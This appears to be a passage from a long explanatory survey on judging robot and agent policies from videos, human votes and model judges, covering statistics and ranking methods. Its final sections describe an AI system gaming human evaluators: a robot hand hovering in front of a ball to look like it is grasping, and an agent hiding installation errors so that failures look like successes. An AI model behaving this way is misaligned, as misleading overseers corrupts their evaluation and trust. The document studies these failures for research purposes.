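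Those two tests used different learning methods and training lengths, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, arms trained on the true reward succeeded at least 99% of the time in both. Confusing two fast runners, as the Humanoid volunteer did, probably harms a learned reward much less than occasionally preferring a spinning robot to a running one.

### When a disagreement is not a mistake

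People can have good reasons to disagree with the true score, which has served as the correct answer so far. On Ant, the labellers preferred an upright posture, so some of their answers presumably conflicted with the score, yet the agent trained on those answers ended up with the higher score.

People may also care about something the score leaves out. That would explain why most of Cao and colleagues' volunteers preferred the lower-scoring clip when the higher-scoring one looked clumsy. The true reward for their window-opening task depends only on how close the window is to its target and how close the gripper is to the handle, not on how smooth or direct the movement is.

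Cao and colleagues do not report how many such pairs there were or how the volunteers split, so the example shows that these disagreements happen but not how often. It also doesn't show that the volunteers misread the clips, because someone who wants a robot in their kitchen may well prefer a graceful attempt that gets slightly less far. That preference is an error only if the window's position was all that mattered, and usually nobody has asked whether a benchmark score measures everything that matters.

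The score and the video may also reflect different behaviour. In the *ICPL* study, the simulator averaged the score over many copies of the task running in parallel. Yu and colleagues measured this average at intervals during training and kept the highest value, but the volunteers saw a video of the policy at the end of training. Suppose a Humanoid policy peaked at 5.9 halfway through training and ended below 4.5. A viewer who ranked its final video below that of a policy that stayed at 4.5 would have judged the videos correctly, but the ranking would contradict the scores in the table.

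The Humanoid volunteer's choice looks like a real error, because the task was to run fast and the volunteer was trying to judge speed. A researcher can measure whether one robot is faster than another. But if a viewer prefers a robot because it moves more naturally, the researcher has to decide whether natural movement is part of the task.

### What viewers expect of the agent

People's judgements also depend on what they have already seen the agent do. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues asked people online to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square by the shortest route that avoided a green area. After each step, the person rated it on a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats).

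The dog's behaviour was in fact scripted. In the first two attempts it was either bad (it walked straight through the green area), alright (it avoided the green area but took a detour) or good (it took the best route). In the third attempt it was always alright. The researchers compared how people rated the first step of that third attempt, which was identical for everyone:

| Earlier behaviour | Mean rating | Median rating |
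|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People rewarded the step when it was an improvement and punished it when it was not. They seem to have been rating the change in the dog's behaviour more than the step itself.

People here were giving live feedback to a learner, which they may treat differently from evaluating a video. The result is most worrying for methods in which people rate one clip at a time, since a mediocre run may get a high rating if it follows several terrible ones. Asking viewers to choose between two clips reduces this problem somewhat because they bring the same expectations to both, but it helps less if they know which policy made each clip and have seen one of those policies fail before.

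*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) tested how viewers' expectations affect their judgments of paired driving videos. Both simulated cars in each pair drove legally, but one drove faster, in a way that could go wrong if it made a small mistake, and the other drove more cautiously. Before seeing 15 such pairs, some participants watched the car overtake safely and obey traffic laws, others watched it drift across lanes and crash into obstacles, and a third group saw no introductory video.

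Participants who had seen the crashes chose the cautious car more often than those who had seen the safe driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If one person is drawn at random from each group, the chance that the one who saw the crashes leans more towards caution is 31 percentage points higher than the chance of the reverse. The group without an introductory video did not differ significantly from either of the others, but the study could have missed a modest difference because it had 46 people per group and included only answers given with extreme confidence.

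Labels influenced in this way are not necessarily worse for training. Suppose a car takes a short road along a cliff edge and arrives safely. That route is better for a car with perfect control, but a car with poor control that is trained to take it may drive off the cliff. Dandekar and colleagues simulated this in a small grid with two cliff squares, varying how often the agent moved at random and how often the simulated labeller assumed it would.

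For an agent that never moved randomly, labels that correctly assumed this led to an average return of 7.92, while labels that assumed a 50% random-move rate led to 3.47. For an agent with a 50% random-move rate, the correct assumption led to −7.36, and assuming no random movement led to −8.45. The correct assumption did best at three of the four rates tested.

The driving participants knew that their answers would help improve the car, so it was reasonable for them to think about what it might do later. People who vote on a finished policy, however, are judging how it behaves now, and they use beliefs about its skill in place of runs they have not seen. Showing them more runs is better than having them rely on an impression from one earlier crash.

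### Agreement between viewers

Outside benchmarks, researchers have no true score to check viewers against, but they can check viewers against each other. Suppose two people each pick the truly better clip 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of pairs. They agree on 68% of pairs if each is right 80% of the time, and on 50% if both are guessing.

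Low agreement is a warning that viewers are unreliable or understand the question differently. High agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, because they may tend to make the same mistakes. If running direction made policy 2 look faster to one volunteer, it probably would have done so for many others, and ten viewers could have agreed on the wrong robot.

The studies above give little information about how well viewers agree with each other. Christiano and colleagues suggest that inconsistency between contractors labelling the same run may partly explain why human labels did worse on Atari, but they give no figure. Yu and colleagues report only the best result for each task and do not make clear whether each volunteer worked on one task or all five, so readers cannot compare the volunteers.

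Another check is to include pairs with an obvious answer. Dandekar and colleagues asked participants to compare a car driving normally with one crashing into a guardrail, and another driving normally with one running a red light. They kept only participants who strongly preferred the normal driving and were extremely confident. After this and other quality checks, 146 of the 259 participants remained.

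The figure suggests that a vote among people recruited online can include many careless or confused answers unless someone filters them out. It doesn't mean that over 40% preferred a crash, because some of those excluded may just not have been extremely confident. These checks detect inattention, but a participant who can recognise a crash may still be unable to tell which of two competent drivers is better.

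### Models as video judges

Because human viewing is slow, researchers have tried using vision-language models instead. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 of them on 2,831 videos of 14 types of real robots. Each model watched a whole episode, read the instruction, and rated the robot's progress from 1 to 5. People had verified the correct ratings.

The main measure was the mean absolute error, the average distance between the model's rating and the correct one:

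$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\hat{r}_i - r_i|$$

Here $\hat{r}_i$ is the model's rating of episode $i$, $r_i$ is the correct rating and $N$ is the number of episodes. Suppose the correct ratings of three episodes are 5, 3 and 1, and a model rates them 4, 3 and 3. Its ratings are off by 1, 0 and 2, so its mean error is 1.

No model did well on every kind of task. Two small models that Lee and colleagues trained for the purpose, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, ranked first and fourth, ahead of much larger general-purpose models. The ranking dates from January 2026, and newer general-purpose models have come out since. Lee and colleagues also trained real robots using the ratings as rewards. Their 8-billion-parameter model led to higher success rates than Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, but rewards from people worked best.

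Most public robot recordings show successful demonstrations, so failures for the training data were scarce. Lee and colleagues created them by cutting successful videos short, so that the robot appeared to stop partway, and by pairing successful videos with a different instruction. For example, a video of an arm opening the middle drawer becomes a failure if the instruction is to open the upper one. A judge trained on such pairs has to check which drawer moved, not just whether the pull looked competent.

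More accurate judges also trained better policies. Lee and colleagues took versions of one judge from different stages of its training, measured each version's error on held-out episodes, and used each as the reward in three simulated manipulation tasks. Accuracy correlated with the resulting policy's performance at 0.83. In the simulator the correct ratings came from the true score, so this result doesn't depend on human opinion. But it covers only versions of one model on three tasks, and the correlation may be weaker among judges that make different kinds of mistakes.

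A low average error also doesn't guarantee that a judge ranks two policies correctly. Suppose the correct ratings average 3.5 for policy A's episodes and 3 for policy B's, with every episode between 2 and 4. A judge that rates every episode one level too low has a mean error of 1 but still ranks A above B. Another judge rates A's episodes correctly but B's one level too high, perhaps because B moves more smoothly. With equal numbers of episodes, its mean error is only 0.5, but it gives B an average of 4 and ranks B above A.

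Using people to check the ratings also has a drawback. On the real-robot videos, a model scored as error-free would agree with careful viewers even where the footage misled them. A model that supplied the training reward is a poor choice for the final evaluation. Robometer, for example, would again have given high scores to openings of the wrong drawer.

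## Reading a vote between two policies

Some tasks have no true score, so the vote itself is the result. One such task is making a simulated humanoid jump like a real person, which Yu and colleagues gave to *ICPL*, their method for rewriting reward code after people choose among videos.

A minimum height is an easy criterion to write, but the most common way of meeting it was what Yu and colleagues call a "leg-lift jump". The robot raises one leg, which lifts its centre of mass, pushes off with the other, and then lowers the raised leg to stay in the air longer. The robot leaves the ground, but people don't jump like that.

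In the first round, the volunteer passed over the leg-lift jump and chose a video in which the robot seemed to be trying to jump with both legs but never left the ground. A program that chose by height would have rejected that video. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the robot was bending both legs and lowering its upper body to shift its weight, much as a person does. Rewards that produced leg-lift jumps improved little in later rounds, so choosing by height would probably have stalled progress.

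For the final comparison, 20 new volunteers each watched two videos in random order. One showed a policy trained with human feedback. The other came from a baseline in which the language model wrote 36 reward functions without feedback in each of five repetitions, and a volunteer picked the best video. Seventeen of the 20 preferred the policy trained with human feedback.

### What 17 votes to 3 establish

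If the volunteers had no preference and each picked at random, all 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, ways for the 20 votes to fall would be equally likely. Of these, 1,351 give the first policy at least 17 votes, a probability of 0.13%. The two-sided exact binomial test also counts results that are just as lopsided in the other direction, which doubles the probability to 0.26%. The resulting p-value of about 0.003 makes random picking a poor explanation for this vote.

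The share of all similar viewers who would prefer the first video is less certain. The textbook 95% interval around 85% runs from 69% to just over 100%, which is impossible. The Wilson interval behaves better in small samples:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With an observed share $\hat p$ of 0.85, $n = 20$ votes and $z = 1.96$, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to 95%, so even its lower end is a clear majority.

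But this interval applies only to viewers of these two videos. All 20 people watched the same pair, so their votes don't show how the same policies would look in another episode, or what would happen if someone trained a new policy on the same reward with a different random seed (the number that sets the random choices during training). The language model might also write a much better or worse reward if the whole procedure ran again with another volunteer.

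Suppose two methods are equally good, and each produces a two-legged jump half the time and a leg-lift jump the other half. If a researcher trains one policy with each method, there is a 50% chance that one policy will jump with two legs and the other won't. A vote between those two policies could easily come out 17 to 3, with the same p-value of 0.003, even though neither method is better. Asking 200 viewers would make the p-value far smaller, but it wouldn't make the conclusion about the methods any more reliable.

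More generally, suppose the share of viewers who prefer the first method's policy averages 60% over all the pairs of policies that the two methods could produce, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points from pair to pair. If $m$ pairs share $N$ votes equally, the standard error of the estimated average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3^2}{m} + \frac{0.15}{N}}$$

where 0.15 is the average variance of a single vote within a pair. Twenty votes on one pair give a standard error of 31 points, and 200 votes on that pair only reduce it to 30. Twenty votes on 20 different pairs give 11 points. Unfortunately, viewers are cheap, while each round of *ICPL* policies took hours to train.

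A vote also counts how many people prefer a policy, without measuring how strongly. Seventeen people with a slight preference produce the same result as 17 with a strong one. A policy can win with a bad jump if voters think the other policy's jump is worse.

### Rare failures

A single video is especially weak evidence about occasional failures. If a policy fails in a fraction $f$ of its episodes, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent, randomly chosen episodes is $(1-f)^n$. For example, if the humanoid falls over on landing in 5% of episodes, the chance of seeing no fall in ten episodes is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. It takes 59 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall.

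When no failures appear, the same formula gives an upper bound, which is the failure rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no failures. The bound is close to $3/n$, an approximation that statisticians call the rule of three and that is a little high for small samples.

| Episodes watched | Chance of missing a 5% failure rate | Upper bound if none fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
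| 10 | 60% | 26% |
| 25 | 28% | 11% |
| 59 | 5% | 5% |
| 300 | Practically zero | 1% |

Published results can hide this uncertainty. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboColosseum*, tested robot policies in 25 trials per task. One of them, LingBot-VLA v2, opened a drawer with a Franka arm in all 25, and the results table gives its success rate as 100% with a standard error of zero. The usual formula for the standard error always gives zero when every trial succeeds, but a policy that fails one time in ten would still have a 7% chance of passing 25 trials in a row. On a two-armed robot, evaluators stopped the same model's drawer test after a single trial for safety reasons. (It had learned from separate demonstrations there, so this was a different policy.)

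The arithmetic also assumes that the episodes are independent. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) describes a simulated factory in which a robot does one job after another without a reset, so a part left in the wrong place during one job can spoil the next. Treating each job as an independent observation would make the results look more certain than they are. The paper recommends counting whole runs instead, or using a method that accounts for the dependence between jobs.

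Researchers can cover more episodes without lengthening the viewing time by showing each volunteer a different pair. With the 20 jump volunteers, this would have covered 20 episodes per policy, and a failure that occurs in 5% of episodes would have had a 64% chance of appearing at least once. But one fall would probably have changed only one vote, turning 17 to 3 into 16 to 4. That is a small change for a fall that would break an expensive robot, so someone needs to count failures separately and decide how serious they are.

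### From votes to a ranking

With more than two policies, researchers usually turn the votes into a score for each one. The *Elo* system, which comes from chess, updates the scores after every comparison. On the usual scale, a policy rated 1600 has a 64% chance of beating one rated 1500. The winner gains a fixed maximum, say 32 points, multiplied by its predicted chance of losing, and the loser drops by the same amount. In this example, the higher-rated policy gains about 12 points if it wins and drops about 20 if it loses. Because each update starts from the current scores, the final ranking can depend on the order of the comparisons.

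The Bradley-Terry model uses the same kind of win probability but fits all the votes at once, so their order makes no difference. The score gap that best fits a 17 to 3 vote is the natural logarithm of 17/3, about 1.73, which is 301 points on the Elo scale. Converting the Wilson interval in the same way gives a range from about 100 to 500 points, so a leaderboard that printed only "301" would make the result look much more precise than it is.

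Bradley-Terry can also rank policies that have never been compared directly. If A beats B three times out of four and B beats C three times out of four, the model multiplies the odds and predicts that A will beat C nine times out of ten. This reduces the number of comparisons needed, but it assumes that a single score can describe each policy. If C in fact beats A three times out of four, each policy wins one matchup and loses one, and all three get the same score.

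*TrueSkill*, a third system, represents each agent's skill as a bell curve centred on the current estimate, with a width that shows the uncertainty. A new agent's score moves quickly because its curve is wide, then settles as comparisons accumulate. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues chose TrueSkill over Elo in *BEDD* (2023) partly because Elo doesn't estimate uncertainty.

The organisers of the MineRL BASALT competitions needed to rank agents on Minecraft tasks that are hard to capture in a reward function. Agents had to find a cave, make a waterfall and photograph it, pen a pair of animals in a village, and build a house in the local style. Under the plan in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021), the organisers would run the submitted agents in test worlds and pay people to compare the videos, at about $100 per submission.

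In 2021, judges called 80% of those comparisons a draw. In 2022 the figure was between 27% and 44%, depending on the task, according to *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (2023). The organisers had switched from a small pool of contractors to a larger online platform, but teams also started from a more capable Minecraft agent that year, so it's unclear how much of the drop came from the change of judges.

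The treatment of ties can matter more than the choice of rating system. Jangir, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RobotArena ∞*, recorded ties but left them out when fitting their Bradley-Terry scores. Suppose two policies tie in 90 comparisons out of 100, and the first wins eight of the other ten. Without the ties, it appears to win 80% of the time. If each tie counts as half a win, its share is 53%.

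The evaluation data that Milani and colleagues released from the 2022 competition contain 3,049 comparisons of 17 agents, including two human experts and an agent that acted at random. The 65 judges spent 273 hours on them, more than five minutes per comparison. The 17 agents form 136 pairs, and there were four tasks, so the judges compared each pair fewer than six times per task on average. This was enough to separate the humans, who scored 2.43 and 2.17, from the best program, which scored 0.73, but it is much weaker evidence for the order of two programs with similar scores.

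### How stable the order is

RoboArena, the robot comparison run by seven universities, avoids one weakness of the humanoid vote, which relied on a single pair of videos. RoboArena's evaluators chose their own scenes and tasks, so its 612 comparisons cover hundreds of instructions. To check the ranking from these pairwise votes, Atreya and colleagues had evaluators run the other five policies on every task as well, 4,284 runs in total, and ranked all seven policies by average progress. The pairwise ranking matched this full ranking more closely than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 episodes per policy. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good match.

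This is encouraging, though the fuller ranking came from the same scenes and evaluators as the votes, which gave the votes an advantage over the conventional test. Each entry was also a single trained policy, so the result doesn't show that retraining the seven policies would produce the same order.

Comparing every pair of the seven policies takes 21 tests. If all seven were equally good and the tests were independent, testing each pair at the 5% level would give a 66% chance of at least one false difference. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by 21 and requires a p-value below 0.0024 for each pair. The humanoid vote's p-value of 0.0026 would be slightly too high.

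Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *AnyRank*, developed a correction that needed up to 50% fewer robot trials than Bonferroni. It starts with a total allowance for error, divided among the pairs of policies. Whenever it settles one pair, it moves that pair's share to the pairs still undecided. It also directs new trials to where they are most useful. If the evidence can't separate two policies, it leaves them tied.

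The stricter method found only three levels among the seven RoboArena policies after 5,106 runs, at 90% confidence. It could not separate the five policies with average progress between 40% and 46%. Below them came one policy at 35% and another at 5%. The standard Bradley-Terry model ranked all seven, but the policies in second to fifth place, which all belong to the group of five, had been in a different order after 2,450 runs.

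In a test with four policies, Bradley-Terry ranked a policy called PG-Diff above π0-FAST, which made more progress on average. Badithela and colleagues also count this as an error, but it is less clearly one, because Bradley-Terry used people's preferences, and Atreya and colleagues found that preferences and progress scores disagreed in 11% of comparisons. Evaluators often gave two policies the same score but preferred the one that moved more decisively. In one case both policies finished the task, but one dropped a computer mouse too early and had to pick it up again. Viewers could consistently prefer a policy that makes slightly less progress, so the two rankings could differ and both be correct, since one measures preference and the other measures progress.

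Researchers also need a rule for when to stop collecting votes. Someone who tests at the 5% level after each of five equal batches, and stops at the first significant result, has about a 14% chance of finding a difference that isn't there. Sequential tests account for this repeated testing. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) uses one that adapts the number of trials to how close the two policies are, so a large difference takes few trials to detect. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extended the idea to scores for partial progress and needed up to 70% fewer trials than standard tests with a fixed sample size. Telling policies apart took fewer trials with progress scores than with success alone, since two failed attempts can differ in how far they got.

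### Agreement with other measures

Another way to test a ranking is to compare it with one from a different kind of evaluation. Jangir and colleagues collected 8,749 comparisons from online workers, who watched side-by-side videos of simulated robots in 70 environments. Workers first had to judge at least eight of ten easy pairs correctly, and before voting they described what each robot did. Their votes put six policies in the same order as the progress scores from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a vision-language model.

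The model received the simulator's data on the positions of the robot and objects, which the workers didn't have. Its scores could also reward luck. In one set of environments, a policy called Octo scored well by slowly lowering its arm to the table, where the target object happened to be. Matching rankings are good evidence about the policies' average performance in the tested environments, but they don't show that either measure is right about a particular clip.

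*RoboWorld* (2026) replaced the physical robots with a neural network that generates video of what would happen next, and had GPT-4o score the results. Across eight policies, the scores had a correlation of 0.989 with the RoboArena leaderboard. A high correlation can be misleading when one policy is far worse than the rest. For example, if we take the average progress of the seven policies in the *AnyRank* analysis and reverse the order of all the scores except the worst, the reversed scores still have a correlation of 0.89 with the originals, even though the best policy is now sixth. The rank correlation, however, falls to −0.25. *RoboWorld* reports a rank correlation of 0.970, so its agreement with the leaderboard doesn't depend on one bad policy.

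*MESA* (2026), a simulated benchmark, also reproduced the RoboArena order, except for one reversed pair in the middle. It compared the same policy designs after retraining them on simulated data. The original policies, trained on real robots, succeeded too rarely in the simulator to rank.

### What a single rank hides

The 2021 BASALT leaderboard shows how much can disappear into an average. These are the normalised TrueSkill scores of the top three teams from *Retrospective on the 2021 BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2022):

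| Task | KAIROS | obsidian | NotYourRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a cave | −0.23 | 1.07 | 0.44 |
| Making a waterfall | 2.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Penning animals | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.59 |
| Building a house | −0.06 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Average of the four | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.55 |

KAIROS won because of its score on the waterfall task. It averaged slightly below zero on the other three tasks, and without the waterfall task it would have ranked below both of these teams and the fourth-place team. NotYourRL was the better choice for building animal pens.

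Even a score for one task can combine several abilities. Milani and colleagues asked judges additional questions about each pair of videos and found that the best program of 2022, by the team GoUp, created waterfalls almost as reliably as people did but was worse at choosing a location and taking the photograph. The questions also helped check the judges. The random agent should do badly on everything except avoiding harm, so a good score elsewhere would suggest unreliable answers.

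Ranks also don't show how well a policy performs in absolute terms. In *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen and colleagues collected 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, covering five specialised robot policies and three general-purpose AI models. MolmoAct2 ranked first among the specialised policies in all six task categories. Its expected score against an average system was between 58% and 77%, where the policy that made more progress won and a tie counted as half a win. But it completed only 6% to 13% of its tasks. Suppose one policy succeeds 10% of the time, its rival never succeeds, and the first gets slightly further in 60% of the cases where both fail. The first policy would then win 64% of the comparisons despite failing 90% of the time.

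Nguyen and colleagues therefore based their main ranking on whether each policy succeeded, using a model in which the chance of success depends on the policy's ability minus the task's difficulty. The task's estimated difficulty rises when both policies fail and falls when both succeed, whereas a tied vote would not distinguish the two cases.

A different robot or different training data can also change which policy ranks higher. When Nguyen and colleagues trained the specialised policies further on 100 demonstrations per task, GR00T N1.7 came first on a low-cost arm, with an 82% success rate, but third on the Franka arm, with 42%. Agreement between the rankings on different robots was 0.24, on a scale where 0 means none and 1 means identical orders. Rankings from before this extra training also predicted the later rankings poorly.

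## What the camera does not show

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was meant to learn to grasp objects from people's choices between videos. Instead, it put its hand between the camera and the object, so it appeared to be grasping it. People mistook this for success, and training reinforced it.

The robot could learn this without any notion of an audience, because a hand in front of a ball looks much like a hand around a ball in a flat picture. The two get similar labels, and hovering in front of the ball is far easier than grasping it. The volunteer who misjudged which simulated Humanoid ran faster made a different kind of error, because that footage contained the answer, while the footage of the hand had too little depth information for even a careful viewer to be sure.

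Joint torque is a less obvious example from the same research project. Christiano and colleagues dropped the torque penalty from their robots' true rewards, which made the benchmark fairer to viewers, who can't see torque. But high torque wears out the gears of a real robot. The learned reward could still depend on torque, because the reward networks received the robot's actions, which in these tasks are the torques. If the labelers didn't deliberately judge torque, the reward a network gives a hard push depends on whatever happened to accompany hard pushes in the clips.

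Many other quantities are missing from a video. A gripper can press on a cup with 5 newtons or 50 and look the same until the cup breaks. A motor that holds an arm outstretched uses energy although nothing moves. An elbow can knock over a glass just outside the frame. If two policies differ only in such things, their videos are identical and viewers can only guess which policy is better. The problem is worse when the hidden damage comes with a visible improvement, such as a faster or steadier grip, because viewers will then prefer the more harmful policy.

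### What viewers believe they saw

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, developed a mathematical model of this problem. A trajectory $\tau$ has a true return $G(\tau)$, but the viewer sees only the clip $O(\tau)$. From the clip, the viewer forms a belief $B$, which gives a probability to each trajectory that might have produced it. The return that the viewer believes in is the average over those possibilities:

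$$G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) = \sum_{\tau'} B(\tau' \mid O(\tau))\, G(\tau')$$

If a held ball is worth 1 and a viewer thinks there is an 80% chance that a hidden ball is in the hand, the clip has a believed return of 0.8, whether or not the hand is holding it.

The viewer then chooses between clips with Bradley-Terry probabilities, using believed returns in place of true ones. The software that fits the reward works as if the viewer saw everything, so with enough labels it recovers the believed return (up to a constant, which doesn't affect training), and the policy learns to maximise that. $J(\pi)$ is the average true return of a policy $\pi$, and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ is its average believed return.

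The *overestimation error* of a trajectory is the believed return minus the true one if that difference is positive, and zero otherwise. The *underestimation error* is the same thing in the other direction. Averaging these over a policy's runs gives $\bar E^+(\pi)$ and $\bar E^-(\pi)$. Lang and colleagues use them to define two faults, each relative to a reference policy, which is normally the one that is truly best:

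- A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its average overestimation error is higher than the reference policy's and it also looks better to viewers.
- A policy shows *overjustification* if its average underestimation error is lower than the reference policy's but its true return is also lower. It gives viewers a more accurate picture at too high a price.

Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who meets an advisor for an hour each week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest on next steps. Spending the whole hour on last week's work would leave the advisor better informed but make worse use of the meeting.

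Neither definition mentions intent. Both compare averages, so a policy can meet the definition of deceptive inflation without representing the viewer at all.

Their main theorem concerns cases where training on viewers' choices picks the wrong policy. Suppose that the truly best policy is not among those that look best, and that training picks a policy that looks best but is not truly best. The chosen policy must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof is short. Since the believed return exceeds the true one by the overestimation error minus the underestimation error,

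$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^-(\pi)$$

The chosen policy looks better than the best policy but is actually worse, so the difference between its apparent value and its true value (apparent minus true) is larger. This difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, so the chosen policy must have higher overestimation, lower underestimation, or both. Higher overestimation in a policy that looks better is called deceptive inflation, and lower underestimation in a policy that is worse is called overjustification.

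The theorem assumes that the same trajectory always produces the same clip. It also assumes the choice model described above, unlimited comparisons, and training that finds the best policy for the reward it receives. Lang and colleagues accept that real people don't choose this way, and they call the assumption optimistic because they expect problems in practice to be at least as bad. But the theorem allows the viewer to hold any belief, from perfectly rational to absurd.

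Another condition is that the viewer in the model doesn't know which policy made the clip. A viewer who knew the policy exactly, understood the environment and reasoned perfectly would estimate the policy's average return correctly even from a blank screen. For example, someone who knows that a hand always hovers won't be fooled when it covers the ball.

### The hand in numbers

An invented example shows how the faults arise. A robot hand can either try to grasp a ball or hover in front of it. An attempted grasp succeeds 60% of the time, and a successful one is worth 1. If the attempt fails, the ball rolls away in view of the camera, but if it succeeds, the closed hand hides the ball. Hovering is worth nothing but hides the ball just as well.

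Suppose viewers always assume that a covered ball is being held. Trying to grasp the ball earns 0.6 on average and appears to earn the same. Hovering actually earns 0 but appears to earn 1, so training on the videos selects hovering. This is deceptive inflation, because hovering has an average overestimation error of 1, compared with 0 for trying to grasp.

A final vote would not reveal the mistake. If each viewer compares one random run of each policy, the two clips look equally successful 60% of the time, and the grasping hand visibly fails the other 40%. Hovering would win every comparison with a clear winner, and adding viewers would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

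To see whether more sceptical viewers would help, let $q$ be the probability that viewers give to a covered ball being held, and add a third policy. It tries to grasp the ball and, if it succeeds, turns the hand to show the ball to the camera. The turn takes time, which reduces the reward for a successful grasp from 1 to 0.9, so this policy's expected reward is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54.

| Policy | True return | Believed, $q=1$ | Believed, $q=0.8$ | Believed, $q=0.5$ |
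|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Hover | 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Grasp and show | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

The plain grasp is truly the best policy, but training never selects it at any of these trust levels. It looks the same as hovering when it works and worse when it fails, so doubt about covered balls lowers the ratings of both. At $q=0.5$, training selects the policy that shows the ball. This policy misleads nobody, but the robot gives up 0.06 to prove what it did, which is overjustification. At $q=0.8$, training selects hovering, which has both faults. It adds an overestimation error of 0.8, and it removes the 0.12 by which viewers underrate the plain grasp.

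Hovering earns more than showing once $q$ exceeds 0.54, the return from showing. A more skilful hand would raise that threshold. With a 95% success rate, showing would earn 0.855, and hovering would earn more only if viewers were trusting enough to push $q$ above that. Hovering is therefore a greater danger on hard tasks, where showing succeeds less often.

### Tests with a simulated viewer

Lang and colleagues' experiments used text logs instead of videos, and a program with a fixed belief in place of a person. In one task, an agent installs graphics drivers, which is worth 1, and can then try to install CUDA, software that depends on them. Success with CUDA adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, but a failure then subtracts 6, because the user dislikes hidden failures. If the log shows only that the drivers were installed, the agent may have stopped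 there, or it may have tried to install CUDA, failed, and hidden the errors.

With a 50% chance of success, attempting the installation with errors logged earns 3.5 on average, and attempting it with errors suppressed earns 3.0. But if the viewer thinks a silent log is equally likely to mean that the agent stopped or that it hid a failure, suppressing errors appears to earn 4.5, and training selects it. Training would select open logging only if the viewer were more than 83% sure that a silent log meant a hidden failure.

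A suspicious viewer can also lead the agent to learn the wrong behavior. When the installation has a 10% chance of success, the agent should stop after the drivers and collect 1. But a viewer who is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure values stopping at −4.4. The agent therefore learns to attempt the installation openly, for an average of −2.5, because the viewer rates a visible failure above an unexplained silence.

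In the second task, the agent installs Python and then, optionally, a package called NumPy. Normal logging is silent if the NumPy installation succeeds. Verbose logging reports success, but the user would rather not read it. Lang and colleagues trained agents on each task in the standard way, and again with software that took the viewer's belief into account:

| Task and chance of success | What the viewer makes of silence | Standard training | Training that accounts for the belief | Truly best |
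|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% sure of a hidden failure | Hides errors | Hides errors | Installs openly |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% sure of a hidden failure | Installs openly | Stops | Stops |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% sure of a silent success | Stops | Installs with normal logging | Installs with normal logging |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% sure of a silent success | Installs with verbose logging | Installs with normal logging | Installs with normal logging |

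Standard training picked the wrong policy in all four cases, and accounting for the viewer's belief fixed three of them. Each result was the same in all ten training runs. Lang and colleagues also varied the viewer's belief and the size of the penalties to see where standard training would switch policies. The switch for CUDA came exactly where they had calculated, and the NumPy results differed from the calculation in only four settings.

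These experiments confirm the algebra in very small environments. The software learned from 28 pairs of trajectories and received the viewer's exact choice probabilities rather than noisy individual answers. The experiments give little indication of how often real viewers hold beliefs that lead to trouble, though the robot hand is evidence that some do.

### Adding a second camera

A hand hovering in front of a ball looks clearly different from a hand holding it when seen from the side. In the invented example, a side view would reduce the believed return of hovering to zero, and the plain grasp would then have the highest believed return.

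The best measurements of what a second view adds come from a test of software judges. Tu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyviewMeter*, adapted the Robometer model to estimate how far a simulated robot had got with a task, on a scale from 0 to 1. They took the correct answers from the simulator's own record of the scene, so an error that every camera shared would still count as an error. One version of the model scored each camera's video separately. Another processed synchronised frames from two cameras together. The table gives the average error for viewing directions similar to those used in training:

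| Task | One camera | Two cameras, scores averaged | Two cameras, processed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a cube | 0.107 | 0.107 | 0.033 |
| Pushing a cube | 0.074 | 0.067 | 0.033 |
| Stacking cubes | 0.140 | 0.145 | 0.046 |
| Inserting a peg | 0.059 | 0.052 | 0.028 |

Averaging two separate scores helped a little on two tasks and not at all on the other two. Processing the views together reduced the error by 41% to 69% compared with averaging, across all simulated tasks and camera groups. On a real robot with one fixed camera and one on the wrist, the reduction was about 21%. The joint model also received the position of each camera, so this comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of processing the views together.

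Averaging scores from different camera angles can give the wrong result. From the front, a cube resting on another can look much like a cube standing behind it. If the front view suggests success and the side view shows a gap, the average score is "half done", when the score should be based on the side view alone. The same reasoning applies to people, although Tu and colleagues did not test them. Each viewer should see both angles, played in sync. If half the viewers see only the front and half see only the side, pooling their votes will mix informed answers with uninformed ones.

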